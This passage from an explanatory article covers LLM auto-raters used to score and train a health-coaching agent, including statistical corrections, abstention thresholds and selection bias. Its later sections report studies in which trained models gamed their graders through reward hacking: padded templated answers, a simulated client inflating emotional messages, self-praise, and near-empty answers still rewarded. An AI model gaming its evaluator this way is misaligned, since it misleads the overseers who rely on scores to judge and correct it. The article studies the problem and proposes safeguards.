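| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration sample | −8.9 | −33.0 |
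| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, a sample for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's biology answers, with a Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Because Rogan–Gladen divides by *J*, a small value magnifies every error.

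Using separate samples removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 points just missed the true value. It did much better in maths, where its interval included the true difference.

Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model before sharing a calibration sample, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share. Sharing can still be unsafe without a clear difference. In maths, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction gave the wrong model a confident lead. Estimating *J* for each model also requires human ratings of both, which reduces the amount of human rating that sharing saves.

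Anyone who publishes auto-rater scores should therefore say whether they are corrected and by which method, how many human ratings the correction used, and whether those ratings came from the same system. Fiedler's checklist also includes sensitivity, specificity and *J*, with intervals, and a statement of which sources of error the main interval includes. If *J* is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method with the most favourable result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the auto-rater's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output. That would suit a coach whose medical replies are harder to judge than its bedtime advice.

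### Sending uncertain cases to people

A corrected average doesn't help decide whether to block a particular reply. For that, the auto-rater could decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

The team has to measure the auto-rater's confidence and set a threshold for abstaining, because an auto-rater may rarely abstain even when given the option. In the German study, both physicians and auto-raters could abstain. The physicians did so more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine auto-raters abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and two of the strongest never did.

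*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The evaluation team chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and counts disagreements among the human-rated cases above it. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate and lowers the threshold step by step while that limit stays under 10%. For example, 12 disagreements in 200 cases give an upper limit of 8.8%, so the threshold passes. Fifteen disagreements give 10.5%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is 7.5%.

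The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases for people to judge. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to about 10 points by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities.

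They then arranged three models in order of cost, and each passed its uncertain cases to the next. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the models decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. The target was 85% on Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people 78% of the time. The models decided 63.2% of cases there and met the target in 91.0% of trials. A person would still need to judge the remaining cases, which made up more than a third of the total in both tests.

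Like the corrections above, the guarantee assumes that the calibration sample is a random sample of the cases to be judged. Jung and colleagues also calibrated on answers from some models and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of trials. That result is encouraging for a team that updates its coach, though a new version could differ in ways that these chatbots didn't.

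Without such a procedure, a confidence threshold is largely arbitrary. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses an auto-rater that reasons in several steps, states its confidence in each, and multiplies these confidences. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, and five give 0.59. A case can therefore fall below the threshold just because the auto-rater took more steps. If every stated confidence is too high, the product may also be too high.

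Abstention can also bias the average, as Dorner and colleagues point out. Suppose the auto-rater decides 600 of 1,000 coaching replies, of which 95% are good, and abstains on 400, of which 70% are good. Averaging only the decided cases would give 95%, but the true figure is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. People therefore need to rate the other 400, or a random sample of them, and the team has to give those ratings a 40% weight in the average.

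As with triage, the most serious failure is an auto-rater that is confident and wrong, and the agreement target doesn't prevent it. An auto-rater that confidently calls 15 unsafe replies safe but judges the other 585 decided cases correctly still agrees with people 97.5% of the time, above a 90% target. If it is as confident about those 15 as about the good replies, no confidence threshold can separate them.

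A coaching team could set a separate target for the replies that the auto-rater confidently rates as safe, for example that fewer than 1% of them are actually unsafe. To establish this with 95% confidence, clinicians would have to read about 300 of these replies, picked at random, and find none unsafe.

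## Using the scores to choose and train agents

Suppose two versions of the sleep coach have true average scores of 3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, and scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of 1.0. If the auto-rater scores *n* conversations with each version, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*). The last column assumes that the auto-rater adds 0.15 points to the weaker version because its replies are longer.

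| Conversations per version | True gap in standard errors | Chance that the better version wins | The same chance with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.4 | 92% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 2.8 | 99.8% | 8% |

The bias lifts the weaker version's average to 3.95, so a larger sample only makes the wrong choice more likely. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, splits the measured gap into two parts:

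measured gap = true gap + (average error on A − average error on B).

Here that is 0.10 + (0 − 0.15) = −0.05. An auto-rater that scored both versions one point too high would still rank them correctly, because the errors would cancel. The number of conversations needed is proportional to 1/gap², so a true gap of 0.05 requires four times as many as a gap of 0.10.

### Picking the best of many candidates

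Choosing the highest scorer from a larger group creates another problem. Suppose a team writes 16 versions of the coach's instructions. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of one unit, and so do the errors in their scores. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 units. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.5 units. But the winner is only 1.25 units better than average, because half of its lead is error. In general,

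real share of the winner's lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the error came from the particular conversations in the test, the winner's score would drop to about 1.25 units above average on a new set of conversations. But if the auto-rater overrates something about the winner's style, the score would stay near 2.5, and only a different rater could reveal the problem.

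A team that rewords the coach's instructions every week and keeps the best-scoring version is repeating this selection against one auto-rater. Score gains are usually least reliable in later rounds, because the team has already made the easy improvements and the candidates differ less in quality. If the spread in quality shrinks to a third of the spread in error, only 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of each week's gain in score is real. Quality can even fall if the wordings that raise the score tend to make the coaching worse, for example by padding the replies.

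### From ratings to training

Training automates the same selection on a much larger scale. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the auto-rater's scores determine which of two replies is better, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same prompt and the auto-rater scores each one, often with a rubric. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to its advantage:

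advantage = (reply's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If the auto-rater accepts only one of eight replies, that reply has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven of the eight, each accepted reply has an advantage of about 0.35.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a coach in motivational interviewing. GPT-5.4-mini scored each of the coach's messages from 1 to 5 on three qualities: drawing out the client's own reasons to change, responding well to reasons against changing, and empathy. At selected points the coach drafted three replies, and a simulated client gave three answers to each. The conversation branched in this way for several turns. A reply's total included a discounted average of the scores that followed it, which gave a question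 credit for leading to better coaching later. Two replies became a training pair only if one was at least as good on all three qualities and better on at least one.

The researchers also trained the simulated client on the reversed preferences, so that it learned to bring out poor coaching. Against a difficult version of this client, the coach's average score rose from 2.80 after one round of training to 4.25 after twelve. GPT-5.5 scored 3.33 against the same client, even with the full scoring rubric in its prompt. Across four kinds of simulated client, the trained coach averaged 4.24 and GPT-5.5 with the rubric averaged 3.99.

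These gains are hard to interpret because the auto-rater that supplied the training pairs also scored the tests. The researchers chose round 12 because it scored highest against the difficult client, and this selection may also have inflated the gains. The client's training shows how easily a model can exploit a rubric. Coaches lose points under the rubric for encouraging talk of change while a client is upset, and by round 8 the share of the client's messages that the auto-rater classed as emotional had risen from 13.5% to 82.5%.

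One trained practitioner checked 80 of the training pairs without seeing the auto-rater's scores, and agreed with its choice on 62. Agreement was 90% in round 3, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. With 20 pairs per round, the decline could be due to chance, but Long and colleagues plausibly suggest that as the coach improved, its alternative replies became more alike in quality, so the auto-rater's choices depended on subtler differences. The same problem occurs in late rounds of prompt tuning. The pairs were also those with the largest score differences, so agreement may be lower on pairs with closer scores. Nobody rated the trained coach's conversations by hand, and Long and colleagues list a full expert evaluation as a next step.

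### When the training score rises and quality doesn't

If training continues long enough, the auto-rater's score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for reward models in 2023, and several groups have since found it when training with rubrics.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger auto-rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers on a separate benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult HealthBench questions, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the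 score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

The two auto-raters' scores moved in opposite directions, which is evidence of over-optimisation. A gap between their scores would not be enough by itself, because one auto-rater may just be stricter. Many late answers had also turned into templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

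The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. These are Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
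| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with either version of the remedy, at least by Claude's scores. But a team can find the peak only if it tracks a second measure.

Training with a better auto-rater also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. Each run used either GPT-4o-mini as a weak auto-rater or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the results. At regular checks, the researchers took the criteria that the training auto-rater had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel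 models rejected. In the medical runs, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak auto-rater but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak auto-rater peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong one was still improving at the end.

The weak auto-rater made fairly ordinary mistakes: it accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted statements just because they were on roughly the right topic. For a sleep coach, the equivalent would be giving a reply full marks for "mentions the later bedtimes and suggests one specific change" when it only mentioned the bedtimes.

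However, using a strong auto-rater didn't solve a more serious problem with the rubric itself. When the panel used the rubric to compare the medical model before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

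Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded adding material far more than they penalised mistakes. Criteria for things an answer should contain carried 90% of the weight, and criteria for errors or unwanted content carried under 9%. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and no people rated the trained models, so the panel could also be wrong. However, a bias towards long answers can't explain the panel's judgement, because it chose the shorter answers when it didn't have the rubric.

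Both studies come largely from the company Scale AI and use GPT-4o-mini as the weak auto-rater, so they are not fully independent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by another team (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), instead used known biases that were planted on purpose. One auto-rater scored answers normally, and a second added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. In six of eight runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell.

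The damage also appeared on a separate test, HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. When the planted bias was a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1 after training, lower than where it started.

### What delays it

Exploitation in the runs with planted biases began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers early in training. Exploitation started after step 450 when the feature was much rarer in good answers, and by step 116 when it was about equally common in both. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. A sleep coach, for example, would probably learn to open with reassurance sooner than it would learn to boast about its own advice.

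An auto-rater's flaw also does no harm until the model produces something that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied auto-raters that accept answers with no real content to maths problems. They predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by calculating

exposure = answers per step × share that trigger the flaw × share of those that the auto-rater accepts.

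With 256 answers per step, a flaw that 2% of answers trigger and the auto-rater accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while a flaw that 0.5% trigger and the auto-rater accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. Agents exploited flaws in 12 of the study's 36 main runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

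A more accurate auto-rater can be easier to exploit. On hard problems, an auto-rater that judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly was exploited in all three runs, while one that judged 93.3% correctly was exploited in one of three. The more accurate auto-rater happened to accept some empty answers far more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When most answers are wrong, an accepted empty answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so its advantage is large. The researchers had to plant empty answers in the model's earlier training to study them, because models without that preparation exploited nothing within 300 steps. Such failures also occur without planting. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into near-empty answers, which the auto-rater kept rewarding. Retraining the auto-rater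 on similar answers marked as wrong largely fixed the flaw.

Before training, a team can look for such flaws by sampling the agent's replies and checking which poor ones the auto-rater accepts. The team can also fix the rubric then, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

### The case for noisy auto-raters

An auto-rater does not have to be accurate on single replies to be useful. Mishler tested auto-raters on five tasks, with 25 versions of an agent per task and 50 runs of each version. A program measured how well each run had actually gone. The table shows how closely the auto-raters' scores correlated with the true results, both for single runs of one version and for the versions' averages, and how often the scores ranked two versions correctly.

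| Task | Single runs | Averages | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names and similar items | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting data from contracts | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

TensorZero, which published the article, makes software for building and improving agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The results are still good evidence that an auto-rater can be very useful for choosing between versions even when it is nearly useless for blocking single outputs. However, the comparisons were fairly easy because the versions used different underlying models as well as different prompts. Nobody had tuned the 25 versions against the auto-rater, so the results don't show whether it would stay useful to a team that had been doing so for months.

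Training can also tolerate a lot of noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small models with DPO after deliberately making some preference labels wrong. Even with 45% wrong labels, the trained model beat the original more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, training made the model worse. Below 30%, another ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Dropping the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some kinds of noise, but keeping the model closer to its starting point didn't help.

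By that standard, disagreement on 10% to 35% of pairs in the health-coaching study looks tolerable. But the wrong labels in the 2024 experiments were simulated noise that favoured no particular style. If 20% of a coach's labels are wrong because the auto-rater scores long replies higher, each error trains the coach to write longer ones.

The optimistic case therefore holds when the auto-rater's errors are about the same for every version of the agent, or at least differ less than the versions' true quality does. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, and the team has to stop training before the agent adapts to the errors. Even the weak auto-rater in Yang and colleagues' experiments improved the model for about 240 steps.

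### Safeguards

The first safeguard is a separate auto-rater, from another model family, that plays no part in training or prompt tuning. It should judge some replies without the training rubric, so that it doesn't repeat the rubric's omissions. The cost is manageable if the separate auto-rater only checks progress. Yang and colleagues' stronger auto-rater cost 20 times as much as the one used in training, but it had far fewer answers to score. The team should save the agent at each check so it can return to an earlier version. If the team uses the separate auto-rater to pick the best of 16 saved versions, selection inflates the chosen version's score too, so the final estimate has to come from new conversations and preferably another rater.

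Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second auto-rater. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak auto-rater's score kept rising almost to the end. The difference can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned to follow the rubric it was given.

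Fresh human ratings are the best protection against errors that the auto-raters share. After a training run, people could compare the old and new coaches' replies to 200 questions without knowing which is which. If they choose the new coach 60% of the time, the 95% interval is about 53% to 67%, which is enough to conclude that they prefer it. They should judge the whole reply before they see any rubric.

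Raters can still prefer a coach that doesn't help anyone sleep. To test whether a coach helps, the team can randomly assign users to the two versions and compare an outcome such as how regular their tracked bedtimes are after a month. The share of users who meet their goals would be a worse measure, because a coach could raise it by suggesting easier goals. Such trials are slow and need many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 33% in the share of users with regular bedtimes, the team would need about 3,800 users for each version. That is practical for a major release, but not for every change to the prompt.
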